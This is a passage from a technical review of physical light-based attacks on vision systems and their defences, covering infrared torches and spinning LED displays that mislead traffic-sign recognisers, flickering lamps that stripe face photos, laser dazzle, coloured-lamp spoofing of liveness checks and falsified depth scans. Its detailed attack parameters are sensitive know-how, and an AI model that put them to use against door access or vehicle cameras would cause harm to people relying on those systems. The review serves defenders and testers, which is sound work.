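for every pixel, where b is the brightness change and c the contrast change. The picture is fixed, so the only inputs to the enlarged network are b and c. The method then calculates, layer by layer, upper and lower limits on what the network can compute for all values in a given range. If the correct label's score stays above the wrong label's throughout, the proof is complete. It involves no random sampling, so there is no residual chance of error.

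The extra layer records that all pixels change together. Suppose a classifier subtracts one pixel, 0.5, from another, 0.7, and decides by the sign of the result. If each pixel could vary separately by 0.2, the result could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6, so its sign could change and the decision could not be certified. If both move together, the result is always 0.2. On GTSRB, treating the pixels separately certified an average lightness change of only 0.0025. The extra layer raised this to 0.134, and dividing the range into short pieces and certifying each one raised it to 0.332, close to the 0.365 at which an attack succeeded. Training on altered pictures raised the certified average slightly, to 0.362.

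These networks were small, with 94% to 95% accuracy on GTSRB and 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10. Mohapatra and colleagues calculated the averages for randomly chosen wrong labels, so a guarantee against all wrong labels at once could be weaker.

Both methods' published certificates for brightness and contrast don't cover shadows, side lamps or projected patterns. They apply the same b and contrast to every pixel, whereas a shadow across half a sign needs one value for the shaded half and another for the rest. A certificate for arbitrary small changes to each pixel doesn't cover such a shadow either, because the changes it allows are too small. Li and colleagues combined one with brightness and rotation, and allowed changes with a total length of 0.05, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A shadow that lowers the pixel values in a fifth of a 224 by 224 colour picture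 by 0.3 has a length of about 52.

TSS offers a way to certify classifiers against uneven light, using a method Li and colleagues developed for rotation and scaling. The system adds separate noise to each pixel this time, and tests the smoothed classifier at many closely spaced settings of the change. If every setting in between differs from a tested one by less than the certified length, the proof covers the whole range.

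The calculation looks feasible for a shadow with a fixed outline over that same fifth of the picture. Suppose the pixels there have a brightness of 0.5 and the shadow may remove anything from none to half of the light. Testing in steps of one percentage point takes 51 pictures, and every shadow in the range differs from the nearest of these by a length of at most 0.43. With a pixel noise of σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified length is 0.64, which is enough. Reaching those probabilities would be hard, because noise that strong hides much of the picture.

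The number of test pictures also grows quickly when the attacker can choose more than the shadow's depth. If the shadow's horizontal position, vertical position and size can each take 50 values, a single photograph of a sign needs about 6.4 million test pictures instead of 51. A defender could complete this kind of proof for a few shadows that a known post or wall might cast, but not for a projector with a separate setting for every pixel.

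## Choosing and configuring the camera

Every defence described so far starts from an image the camera has already recorded. Some lighting attacks depend on how the sensor works: it responds to light people can't see, usually exposes its rows at slightly different times, and can't measure brightness above a maximum. A different filter, shutter or exposure setting can stop such an attack before the image is recorded, though each makes the camera worse at something else.

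### Near infrared on faces

People can see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, while common image sensors respond up to about 1,000. An infrared lamp can therefore leave a bright mark on a face in a photograph, even though a bystander sees nothing unusual on the face itself. The mark appears red, purple or magenta depending on the sensor, so the attacker can choose its shape and position but has little control over its colour.

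*Invisible Mask* (2018) applied this to face recognition. An algorithm works out where infrared light should fall on the attacker's face, and a small hidden device produces it. For more than 70% of the people considered in a large set of face photographs, the algorithm found a pattern that infrared light could create. The figure covers only people with some similarity to the attacker, according to the study as quoted in Boing Boing's *Invisible, targeted infrared light can fool facial recognition software* (2018). Because it counts successful computer searches, and the team tried real infrared light on only a few selected victims, it doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed.

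Some face recognisers work entirely in near infrared, because their own infrared lamps let them operate in the dark. They are not a safe alternative, since *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes a stealthy patch designed to fool them. A system can also require a visible face in a colour image, as Windows Hello now does, so that an attacker has to deal with infrared and visible light at once.

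### Near infrared on traffic signs

An attack on a sign can use an infrared laser, a torch or a moving row of LEDs. Sato and colleagues used laser spots in *Invisible Reflections* (2024). Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) write in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that laser equipment costs thousands of dollars and that the spots can make a recogniser return a wrong label, but not one the attacker has chosen.

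Zimmer and colleagues get a chosen label by shining an infrared torch through a film printed with small squares. The squares block the infrared, so parts of the sign keep their normal colours while the rest shifts towards red. Their model of the shift is

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c VIS_r

where VIS_c is the ordinary reading in colour channel c, VIS_r is the ordinary red reading, and ρ_c is a measured factor, unrelated to albedo, that shrinks as the ambient light grows. With invented factors of 0.4 for red and 0.2 for green and blue, a white area of (150, 150, 150) becomes a pinkish (210, 180, 180). A tester can use the same formula to simulate the attack.

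The team's simulations on German signs show how daylight weakens it.

| Light on the sign | Speed limit read as the lowest limit, % | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit, % |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1 | 76.4 |
| 1,000 lux | 95.6 | 73.4 |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5 | 69.2 |
| 3,000 lux | 81.4 | 57.2 |
| 4,000 lux | 41.1 | 15.1 |

In the physical tests, the sign received about 1,000 lux, roughly the light of a heavily overcast day and 1% of direct midday sun. The team tried ten patterns for each of five goals, such as hiding a sign or turning one speed limit into another. All fifty worked indoors, and at least eight of the ten for each goal worked outdoors. Success averaged over 90% at almost all camera positions between 4 and 9 metres away. In footage from a car passing at 10 or 30 km/h, the recogniser was wrong in 80% to 99% of frames. However, the torch stood only two metres from the sign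 and produced clear patterns only up to about 1,100 lux. The attack is therefore a threat at dusk, at night, in tunnels and on dull days, but not in full sun.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used a persistence-of-vision display, a row of infrared LEDs on blades that spin fast enough to draw a shape in the air. With the LEDs off, the spinning blades are almost transparent. The attacker can switch the shape on by remote control when a particular car approaches.

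A camera records the whole shape only if its exposure lasts at least one full turn of the display, which takes 40 milliseconds at 25 turns a second. An exposure of 1 millisecond, as on a bright day, records each blade sweeping through only 9 degrees, so the team consider the attack unworkable in bright daylight.

They placed a 30-centimetre display in front of real signs and measured the share of misread frames in 30-second videos. The table gives the results for a full circle of light, tested on two networks trained on German signs. In each cell, the first figure is for indoor lighting and the second for night with car headlights.

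| Sign and network | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | 41 / 73 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | 3 / 100 | 77 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 56 / 100 |
| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | 4 / 88 | 84 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Both networks recognised every one of these signs correctly when the display was spinning with its LEDs off, so the blades weren't the cause. The circle's position mattered a great deal. When the team moved it to a part of the stop sign that was harmless in their simulation, at most 5.3% of frames were wrong at 5 and 10 metres.

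The team then ran the same recordings through ten other networks. With the circle on the stop sign, eight made no errors at 5 metres, but eight misread every frame at 20 metres. One of those eight also made errors at 20 metres with the LEDs off. At 50 km/h a car covers 5 metres in 0.36 seconds, so a correct reading that first comes at that distance is too late to be much use. In five drives through an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h, a smaller display caused errors in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the network and the drive.

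### Infrared-cut filters and their cost

An infrared-cut filter is a piece of coated or coloured glass that passes visible light and blocks near infrared. Kühr and colleagues tested one by recording the spinning display with the same type of sensor, with and without the filter. Two networks misread every picture taken without the filter and none taken with it. No software defence in these studies performed nearly as well, and the filter works with any recogniser.

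A real filter weakens infrared but doesn't block it completely. If it passes 1%, the attacker needs a lamp 100 times as strong for the same effect. A defender should therefore check how much the filter passes across the whole range of wavelengths the sensor responds to.

The main drawback of an infrared-blocking filter is poorer vision in the dark. An unfiltered camera gathers infrared as well as visible light, so its night images are brighter and less noisy. Zimmer and colleagues report that modern cars often lack these filters because of the expense, the poorer performance in low light and the effect on detecting lane markings, but they did not test a production car's recognition system. Kühr and colleagues mention the loss of night vision but did not measure it, so a defender has to compare night-time accuracy with and without the filter at the site.

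Some security cameras move the infrared filter into place by day and remove it at night. That preserves night vision but removes the protection when infrared attacks work best. A car could instead use two cameras, one with a permanent filter to read signs and one without a filter to detect pedestrians. Signs reflect headlights strongly back towards the car, so the filter would probably impair the camera's view of them less than its view of a pedestrian in dark clothing. At a door, the simplest solution is a lamp that gives enough visible light for the camera to work without infrared.

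The filter does not stop attacks that use visible light. Kühr and colleagues also built a version of their display with coloured LEDs, and its blue, cyan and magenta circles made the recogniser misread a stop sign in every frame at all four distances. People can see the circles, however, so the attack is no longer secret.

### Detecting infrared in software

A camera already in service may have no room for a filter, and ordinary defences only partly replace one. In simulations by Zimmer and colleagues, two kinds of smoothing lowered the attack success rate from 95% to 68% and 62%, and adversarial training lowered it to 63%.

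Both teams therefore built detectors for their own attacks. The detector for the spinning display looks for a patch where all three colour channels are at their maximum. It then counts the very bright pixels in each channel in and around the patch, and raises an alarm if the red and blue counts are both higher than the green count. It flagged between 55% and 99% of attacked frames, depending on the display and the lighting. It gave two false alarms in about 27,000 harmless frames, which at 30 frames a second is one every seven and a half minutes. The harmless frames came from the team's own test scenes, so the rate could be higher on a real street with brake lights and low sun.

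The detector for the printed squares uses Segment Anything, a large network that outlines the objects in a picture, to count the separate shapes on the sign, because an attacked sign has more of them. With photographs from a stationary camera, a limit of 22 shapes reduced the attack success rate to 2% and rejected none of 54 clean pictures, though with so few clean pictures the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. From a moving car, where distant signs are small, the best limit was 9 shapes, and 25% of attacks still succeeded. The team appear to have chosen both limits on the same pictures they used to measure performance, which would make the detector look more effective than it would be on new pictures.

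Each detector would probably miss the other team's attack, because a glowing circle adds only one or two shapes to a sign and a pattern of squares doesn't have to saturate any pixels. Neither team tested its detector against an adaptive attacker, who could dim the LEDs to avoid saturation or use fewer, larger squares.

Checking whether a network's answer stays the same over time might work against the spinning display, because many networks changed their answer as the camera came closer. It would help less against the squares, because Zimmer and colleagues recorded the same wrong answer in 162 of 163 frames during one drive past a sign.

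### How flickering light becomes stripes

Most cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row. If the light flickers quickly, the camera exposes some rows while the lamp is on and others while it is off. This leaves stripes in the photograph, even if the flicker is too fast for people to see.

Suppose each row starts 10 microseconds after the one before and collects light for 250 microseconds. The lamp is on for 500 microseconds, then off for 500.

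| Row | Collects light between (microseconds) | Share of that time with the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 250 | 100% |
| 25 | 250 and 500 | 100% |
| 40 | 400 and 650 | 40% |
| 50 | 500 and 750 | 0% |
| 75 | 750 and 1,000 | 0% |
| 90 | 900 and 1,150 | 60% |
| 100 | 1,000 and 1,250 | 100% |

The pattern repeats every 100 rows. In general, if T is the length of one on-off cycle, D the share of it with the lamp on, and t_d the delay between rows, the bright and dark stripes have widths of

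T D / t_d and T (1 − D) / t_d

rows, with a gradual edge between them. Lamp speed therefore sets the width of the stripes, and exposure time sets how strong they are. The attacker needs to control the room's lamp but doesn't have to aim anything at the face.

In *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this on three volunteers, 18 to 28 centimetres from a phone camera. At 18 centimetres, with cycles of 1,000 to 2,000 microseconds, the wide stripes caused Dlib, an older face detector, to miss 93% to 98% of faces, and two newer ones, MTCNN and RetinaFace, to miss all of them. An earlier version of the work, *An Illumination Modulation-Based Adversarial Attack Against Automated Face Recognition System* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), reported 92%.

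Narrower stripes left the face detectable but caused recognition errors. With a cycle of 800 microseconds, three recognisers matched striped pictures of different people every time at the closest distance. The study calls this dodging, but a false match is closer to impersonation. The attack requires stripes in both pictures, so the attacker has to control the lamp during enrolment as well as at the door. Enrolling people under trusted lamps prevents this form of the attack.

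The camera settings also favoured the stripes. The team fixed the exposure at 1/4,000 of a second, much shorter than a camera would normally choose indoors. They report that the stripes remained when they added window light and another lamp, but give no success rates for that test.

### Repairing the picture or changing the shutter

Fang and colleagues tried to remove the stripes with a Butterworth filter, which suppresses brightness changes that repeat at a given spacing. The table shows the share of attacked pictures that the filter repaired.

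| Attack and software | Short cycles | Long cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden face, Dlib | 100% at 1,000–1,600 µs | 0% at 1,800–2,000 µs |
| Hidden face, MTCNN | 93–100% at 1,000–1,600 µs | 0% at 1,800–2,000 µs |
| Hidden face, RetinaFace | 27–67% at 1,000–1,600 µs | 0% at 1,800–2,000 µs |
| False match, Dlib | 33% at 600 µs | 48% at 800 µs |
| False match, FaceNet | 52% at 600 µs | 15% at 800 µs |
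| False match, ArcFace | 51% at 600 µs | 13% at 800 µs |

An attacker who knows about the filter would choose a longer cycle. The sudden drop from nearly complete repair to none suggests that the result depends heavily on the filter's settings, though wide dark stripes also leave less of the face to recover. A network that fills in missing parts of pictures did little better, and it fills dark stripes by guessing what the person's face looks like.

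Preventing the stripes is more promising than repairing them, although the study tested no changes to the shutter. Its formula for the light that a row collects,

k ∫ l(t) dt, from the start of the row's exposure to its end,

where l(t) is the lamp's brightness and k the camera's gain, is enough to predict their effect.

A longer exposure averages out the flicker. With the lamp in the example, an exposure of 10,000 microseconds covers exactly ten cycles, so every row collects the same amount of light. At 10,500 microseconds, a row collects light from the lamp for 5,000 to 5,500 microseconds, so the brightest row is only 10% brighter than the darkest. The attacker can slow the lamp down, but people start to notice flicker below roughly 200 cycles a second. At that speed, an exposure of 1/30 of a second keeps the difference to about 10%. The long exposure also blends the alternating pictures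 that the VLA attack projects onto a face.

An exposure of 1/30 of a second blurs moving subjects. In that time, a head moving at 30 centimetres a second shifts by 1 centimetre, which may be acceptable for a door camera if people stand still. A car at 50 km/h moves 46 centimetres. In a bright room, the camera also needs a smaller aperture or a grey filter to avoid overexposure.

A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so flicker changes the brightness of the whole frame and can't produce stripes. With an exposure of 250 microseconds, about a quarter of frames would fall entirely within the lamp's off period and come out black if there were no other light. The system can discard those frames and take others. Global-shutter sensors usually cost more and can be noisier in dim light, but they suit cars and moving crowds better than long exposures do. Global shutters don't help against a steady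 projection.

Starting each frame at a random moment moves the stripes to a different place in each picture, so averaging 16 frames would reduce their contrast to about a quarter if the person keeps still. Each frame still has stripes of the same width, which depends on the lamp and the row delay. Random timing also makes the attack easier to detect, since stripes that move on a motionless face must come from the lamp. A sensor that exposed its rows in random order would break each wide stripe into scattered dark rows that a small filter could smooth out, but ordinary camera modules don't offer this.

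### Lasers and glare

A laser shone into the lens can overwhelm the sensor. Each pixel converts light into electrons and can hold only so many. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) simulates a sensor with a limit of 25,500 electrons per pixel. Pixels that the laser pushes past this limit clip and lose all detail of the scene.

Detail also disappears outside the saturated spot. Dirt, grease and scratches on the lens scatter the laser light into halos, streaks and haze. Software could subtract an even haze, but not the random noise that comes with it. The number of electrons a pixel collects varies by roughly its square root, so if the pixel collects 1,000 from the scene, the noise is about 32. If haze adds 20,000, the noise rises to about 145. Even after perfect subtraction, the signal is only about seven times the noise, instead of 32 times.

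A laser typically has to be a million to a billion times stronger to damage a silicon sensor than to saturate it. Most dazzle therefore ends when the laser moves away, but an attacker may need only a few seconds.

Peng and colleagues propose a camera called NeuSee, which has a thin patterned plate at the front of the lens. The plate lowers the peak brightness of a laser's sharp spot by spreading it over many pixels. It also blurs the rest of the scene, so a neural network reconstructs the picture, including the areas still saturated. The team trained the plate and the network together on 100,000 images with simulated lasers of every visible colour. They compared NeuSee with an earlier plate design on 7,000 test images, with lasers up to a million times the saturation level, and report a 10.1% improvement in the average pixel error of the restored pictures.

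The improvement is modest, and all the evidence comes from simulation. The paper also gives two different averages for how much better the new plate suppresses laser light, 5 times in one place and 100 times in another. Even a plate that lowered the peak by a factor of 1,000 would leave a laser of a million times the saturation level 1,000 times too bright, and part of the picture would still be saturated. The network can only fill that part with something plausible. That may be good enough for a photographer, but a system that reads road signs is worse off with a plausible 80 in place of a 30 than with a white blot.

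The team measured image quality, not recognition. Their simulated exposures averaged a tenth of a second, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 1.4 metres. The design covers only visible light, so blocking an infrared laser requires a separate filter. Because the plate blurs every picture, the recogniser depends on the restoration network even when there is no attack.

For now, a defender can use a simpler rule and have the system measure how much of the face or sign is saturated and give no answer above a set limit. The system must then do something safe, such as keeping the door locked or slowing the car, but the attacker can still put the camera out of action. A second camera some distance away helps, because a narrow laser beam has to hit each lens separately. Zimmer and colleagues point out that keeping a beam on a moving car's camera is difficult, which makes fixed cameras easier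 targets.

### Automatic exposure and white balance

Automatic settings can weaken an attack by reducing the camera's response to a bright lamp, but the same adjustment alters the rest of the picture. Suppose the camera aims for an average pixel value of 100 before gamma correction. An attacker raises a tenth of the frame from 100 to 250, which takes the average to 115. The camera shortens the exposure by 13% to bring the average back to 100. The lit area drops to 217, and a sign elsewhere in the frame, which the attacker's light never reached, drops from 120 to 104.

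In the infrared tests, Kühr and colleagues' camera darkened the picture to compensate for the added light from a larger display. At night it chose settings for the dark surroundings, and the glow around the LEDs grew stronger. In dim light, automatic exposure keeps the shutter open longer, which averages out the stripes caused by flicker but helps the camera record a complete turn of a spinning display. In bright light it shortens the exposure, which strengthens the stripes but breaks up the spinning display's shape.

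White balance can spread a colour change across the frame, just as grey-world scaling does. Infrared mostly raises the red channel, so correcting for it makes unlit areas look greenish blue. These colour changes are one reason real displays produced different wrong labels from simulated ones.

Locking the settings prevents these side effects, but it suits only places with stable lighting. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, automatic exposure gave far more accurate results than the average fixed exposure. Outdoors, a defender can instead limit how far and how fast the settings may change. The defender can also base the settings on the face or sign rather than the whole frame, which reduces the influence of a lamp in the background but increases the influence of light on the face or sign itself.

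A camera can also check for changing light by taking two pictures in quick succession, one with twice the exposure of the other. Under steady light, every unsaturated reading before gamma correction should double, apart from noise and the sensor's fixed offset. Flickering lamps and spinning displays usually break this pattern because the two exposures cover different parts of their cycles. Movement also breaks it, so the check works best on a stationary face or sign. A steady infrared torch passes the check, so the camera still needs the filter to block it.

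## Detecting fake faces and projected objects

A liveness check is meant to catch someone holding an employee's photograph up to a door camera, which a filter or a better shutter won't stop. The check can measure several aspects of how an object reflects light.

A live face is curved, and its skin scatters some light beneath the surface before the light leaves. A print is flat and reflects light from paper and ink. A tablet playing a video emits its own light, and its glass faintly reflects the room. A mask has roughly the right shape but usually the wrong material. Passive checks look for these differences under existing light, while active checks add light and measure what returns.

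### Why a photographed photograph looks different

Mishra, Sengupta and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Presentation Attack Detection Using Image Decomposition*, used a network that splits a face picture into albedo, surface normals and lighting. A network trained on faces tends to recover a face-like shape even from a flat print, so the print differs from a live face more visibly in albedo than in surface normals. The team trained the splitting network only on live faces so that it would make larger errors on spoofs, which a second network could detect.

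Contrast accounts for part of the difference. In OULU-NPU, a set of phone videos, the average contrast was 81.6 grey levels for live faces and 72.4 for spoofs. The two groups overlap heavily because each has a spread of about 14 or 15 levels, but a detector can combine contrast with other clues. When Mishra and colleagues equalised the histograms and retrained CDCN, an established spoof detector, its average error rose from 0.2% to 3.5%. Normalising pictures before the liveness check may therefore remove useful evidence. An attacker could also weaken this clue by printing the photograph with more contrast.

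The other clue is double lighting. One light fell on the face when somebody took the original photograph, and another falls on the print in front of the camera. If p is the brightness recorded in the photograph and e the light now reaching the paper, the camera sees roughly

p(x) × e(x)

at each point x. Under a distant lamp, e is the same all over a flat print, so the second photograph looks just like a brighter or darker copy of the first. A nearby lamp lights one side of the paper more than the other. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a lamp at 45° whose distance is eight times half the print's width, and say that the near side receives about 40% more light. That figure accounts only for distance. The light also strikes the far side at more of a slant, and including this raises the difference to about 70%.

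The nine coarse patterns that distant light produces on a matte, convex object contain terms such as x, xy and z². Multiplying them by a brightness that changes steadily across the paper adds terms such as x²y, which belong to the next finer set of patterns, none of which distant light can produce on a matte sphere. The splitting network describes lighting with the nine coarse patterns alone, so it can only attribute the extra variation to the albedo, where it appears as a stain on the skin.

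The theory is sound for a sphere, but there is little evidence that detectors use this trace. The team estimated the brightness gradient in the OULU-NPU spoofs, corrected for it and retrained a simple detector. At a threshold that let 1% of spoofs through, the share of live faces it accepted fell from 53% to 51%, which could easily be chance variation in training.

Splitting the image did help on the datasets used for training. On CASIA-SURF, a detector that used only the colour picture accepted 46.5% of live faces at the same 1% threshold. Adding albedo, normals and contrastive training raised this to 73.9%. A detector with a depth sensor and a near-infrared camera reached 99.97%, so on this dataset the extra sensors helped far more than extra analysis of the colour image. Albedo contributed more than the normals. At a stricter threshold on OULU-NPU, removing the normals improved the result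 from 39% to 53%.

The benefit nearly disappears in the tests on three older datasets. Mishra and colleagues describe these as tests across datasets but label them in the results table as tests across types of spoof. The area under the curve (AUC) averaged 96.71% with albedo and 96.63% for CDCN++, an improved version of CDCN that does not use albedo. Results for the nine kinds of spoof ranged from 73.89% to 100%, so a gain of 0.08 points means very little. The lowest score was for printed photographs in one of the datasets, which are the type of spoof the double-lighting argument concerns.

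### Coloured lamps on printed portraits

A passive check relies on the existing light, which an attacker may control. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvColor, an attack that shines coloured light from an ordinary lamp on a printed portrait until the liveness check accepts it. The portrait is otherwise unaltered, so the recogniser still matches it to the right person.

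An attempt succeeds only if it passes all three stages of the target system: a spoof detector, a check of picture quality and the face match. The attacker sees whether the spoof detector accepts or rejects a picture, but not its confidence score. The attacker's program turns the portrait grey and multiplies the red, green and blue channels by three numbers between 0 and 1. It then searches for numbers that make the detector classify the picture as live. It also varies the brightness and gamma, moves and blurs the picture, and adds a soft glow, so that the chosen colour still works when a real lamp doesn't reproduce it exactly.

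With real lamps, the attack fooled the spoof detector in more than 96% of cases and the whole system in 88%. If both figures came from the same attempts, the quality check and face match together stopped only about one in twelve prints that passed the detector. Cao and colleagues also found a few colours that worked for many portraits, so an attacker doesn't have to repeat the search for each victim.

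Strongly coloured light probably explains the success, because it hides the colour differences between skin and ink. In the simulation, every pixel has the same ratio of red to green to blue, so colour gives no information about the material. A saturated real lamp has much the same effect, even though it doesn't turn the print grey first, because it leaves most of the signal in one or two colour channels.

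The attack is easy to see, but Cao and colleagues argue that this matters little at an unattended door. The industry practitioners they surveyed considered visible, easy attacks more threatening than subtle, complicated ones. A defender can at least reject pictures whose overall colour the site's own lamps and daylight could not produce. An attacker who knew the permitted range could search it for colours that still work, so the tester should do the same. The limit might leave too few colours for the attack to work, but it needs testing because it would also turn away some people standing beside a neon sign.

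### Measuring light that the system adds

In an active check, the phone's screen lights the face while the front camera records it. The best-known designs are *Face Flashing*, by Tang and colleagues (2018), and *Aurora Guard*, by Liu, Tai and colleagues (2019). They differ in detail, but both work roughly as follows.

1. The system picks a random sequence of colours or patterns and shows them on the screen.
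2. The camera records the face under each one, with its exposure and white balance locked so that it doesn't correct the colours away.
3. Software subtracts one picture from another. Steady room light is the same in both and cancels, leaving only the difference made by the screen.
4. The system compares the colours it measured with those it showed, and checks that they arrived on time.
5. It examines how the added light varies across the face to estimate the face's shape.

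Anna's three-patch face illustrates the last step. Its albedos are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and its cheeks are turned about 37° outwards. The room lights everything evenly with strength 0.5, and the screen adds light of strength 0.2 from the front. The print has the same albedos but is flat.

| | Left cheek | Forehead | Right cheek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, screen dark | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Anna, screen white | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
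| Increase divided by the first reading | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Print, screen dark | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Print, screen white | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Increase divided by the first reading | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the screen dark, the two are identical. When it lights up, brightness rises by the same proportion across the print, but by less on Anna's cheeks because they are angled away from the screen. If someone bent the print until its sides also turned 37° away, its three ratios would match hers exactly. A bent sheet has no nose or eye sockets, so the system needs measurements at many more than three points. Aurora Guard passes this kind of reflection measurement to a network that estimates a depth map and decides whether the face is live.

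A tablet playing a video of a face fails in a different way. On a real face, pale skin reflects more of the screen's light than a dark eyebrow does, but the tablet's glass reflects about the same amount everywhere, whatever the video shows.

Subtraction also removes the light from an attacker's steady lamp, such as a coloured lamp used in AdvColor, unless that light saturates the sensor. Active checks should therefore be harder to fool with such a lamp, though no one seems to have published a test of this.

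The random sequence protects against recordings. Four colours and five flashes give 1,024 possible sequences, so a recording made during an earlier sign-in would rarely match the new sequence. Rapid flashing can trigger seizures, so designers can't just flash faster to fit in more colours. Web accessibility guidelines set a general limit of three flashes a second.

### Timing, and faces generated on the spot

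An attacker can imitate the reflections of the random colour sequence by watching the screen, tinting a video of the victim to match and playing it to the camera. The attacker's equipment takes milliseconds to detect each colour, compute a new picture and display it, whereas the reflection from a real face 30 centimetres away arrives about 2 billionths of a second after the light leaves the screen.

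Computing the picture is no longer the slow part. FusionRelight can relight a portrait in about 12 milliseconds, and a plain tint takes far less. With a fast camera and display, the whole delay for a tint could be under 10 milliseconds. A phone recording 30 frames a second captures one every 33 milliseconds, so counting frames isn't precise enough to detect a delay that short.

Face Flashing gets finer timing by using the fact that a screen redraws its picture row by row and a rolling-shutter camera records an image the same way. The position in the image where the reflected colour changes therefore indicates when it changed. If the camera's rows start 10 microseconds apart, a delay of 5 milliseconds moves the change by 500 rows. Face Flashing also shows a band of one colour at a random height on a background of another, which makes the correct response harder to prepare.

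Tang and colleagues report that their system made the right decision in 98.8% of tests overall and 97.3% in the least favourable conditions. These figures don't show how often a spoof gets in, because accuracy combines accepted spoofs with rejected live people, and the two errors have very different consequences. Liu and colleagues collected 12,000 live and spoofed samples for Aurora Guard and say it had already served millions of users, but we can't tell from that how many spoofs went unnoticed.

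The different parts of the check cover different fakes.

| Fake | Colour sequence | Timing | Shape and material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | Correct | Correct | Flat unless bent; paper and ink |
| Recorded video on a display | Wrong | Unrelated to the challenge | Flat glass that gives out light |
| Video generated during the challenge | Can be correct | Late | Picture can have the right shading, but the glass still reflects the screen |
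| Mask | Correct | Correct | Roughly the right shape; material differs |

Prints and masks pass the first two tests because they reflect the screen's light. To detect a good mask, the system has to rely on measuring its material, which is hard to do with an ordinary colour camera.

Timing is meaningful only if the attacker doesn't control the phone. An attacker who has altered the app or the operating system may be able to read the colours before the screen shows them, or falsify the pictures' timestamps. This is a problem for a bank that checks customers on their own phones, but mostly not for a door whose operator owns both the screen and the camera.

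### Why daylight weakens the check

A phone screen lights a face only weakly. A screen with an area of 100 square centimetres and a brightness of 500 candelas per square metre puts about 55 lux on a face 30 centimetres away. If room light alone gives a skin pixel a reading of 150 before gamma correction, a white flash from the screen changes that reading as follows.

| Existing light | Increase from the screen | Change in a reading of 150 |
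|---|---|---|
| Office, 500 lux | 11% | 17 levels |
| Heavily overcast day, 1,000 lux | 5.5% | 8 levels |
| Direct midday sun, 100,000 lux | 0.06% | less than 0.1 level |

A coloured flash is weaker still because it uses only part of the screen's light. Averaging thousands of skin pixels reduces random noise enough to measure a change of a tenth of a level on a motionless face, but a slight turn of the head or a passing cloud can change the reading by far more. Outdoors, the system should therefore measure the reflection's strength and ask for another form of sign-in if the reflection is too weak. Letting people skip the check in bright light would give attackers an easy way around it.

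A fixed gate can use a stronger lamp, shade the area or subtract pictures taken closer together. Dark skin reflects less of the flash, so the signal from it can be weaker and noisier. The operator should measure the rejection rate separately for different skin tones.

### Reflections in the eye

The front of the eye gives a sharper reflection than skin does. At the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate conference in October 2026, Stephanie Schuckers of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte described a check that uses this reflection. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), the user's device shows a series of random shapes, and the camera looks for their reflections in the eye, which must appear in the right order.

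Schuckers presented this as a defence against injection attacks, in which a fake video enters the system without passing through the real camera. The attacker might use software that imitates a camera or replace the data on its way to the server. They would need to add the correct reflection to a deepfake and change it in real time without knowing which shape comes next. Schuckers said this "really raises the bar", and that it is one of many methods that appear to work. The report of her talk includes no error rates.

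The front of the eye acts as a curved mirror with a radius of about 8 millimetres, so the reflection of a 14.5-centimetre screen 30 centimetres away is just under 2 millimetres tall. If a face 15 centimetres wide fills 500 pixels, the reflected screen is about six pixels tall. That is enough to tell a bright screen from a dark one but probably not a star from a circle, so the check needs a high-resolution picture of the eyes. Glasses, windows and half-closed eyelids make the check harder.

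An attacker who can see the challenge may find it easier to draw a few bright pixels in each eye than to relight a whole face convincingly. The eye check then depends on timing and on control of the device, as the colour check does. Using both checks would at least force the attacker to keep the light on the skin consistent with the reflections in the eyes.

### Attacking a sensor that measures depth

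Structured light gives a more direct measurement of shape. A projector casts a known pattern, often in infrared, and a camera slightly to one side records where it lands. The nearer the surface, the further the pattern shifts in the image:

shift = focal length × separation / distance

With a focal length of 600 pixels and 3 centimetres between projector and camera, the shift is 45 pixels at a distance of 40 centimetres. For a nose tip 2 centimetres closer, the shift is 47.4 pixels. For a flat print held squarely in front of the camera, the shift is almost the same everywhere, whatever picture is on it.

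*Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, by Yanjie Li and colleagues (2022), shows that extra light can falsify this measurement. They computed light patterns that make the scanner record false points, where there may be no skin. One version of the attack changes the scanner's own projection, and the other adds a second projector. To predict how a face would reflect the pattern, they treated it as matte and estimated its albedo with SfSNet, the network on which Mishra and colleagues' splitting method is based. The attack worked in simulation and with real light, against recognisers that use sets of 3D points and those that use depth images.

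Changing the scanner's own projection requires access to the device, which most attackers at a door won't have. The second projector is the greater worry. What it has to do depends on how the scanner measures the shift. A common type projects stripes four times, moving them by a quarter of their width between exposures. At one point on the face, the four readings are

I₁ = A + B cos φ, I₂ = A − B sin φ, I₃ = A − B cos φ, I₄ = A + B sin φ

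Here A is the average brightness, B is the strength of the stripes, and φ (phi) is the position within the stripe pattern, from which the scanner computes depth. The scanner finds φ from the differences I₄ − I₂ and I₁ − I₃. Readings of 150, 100, 50 and 100 give φ = 0. A steady lamp that adds 40 to all four readings changes neither difference. Adding 40 to only the fourth reading makes φ about 22°. If a full turn of 360° corresponds to 10 centimetres of depth, the point appears to move by about 6 millimetres.

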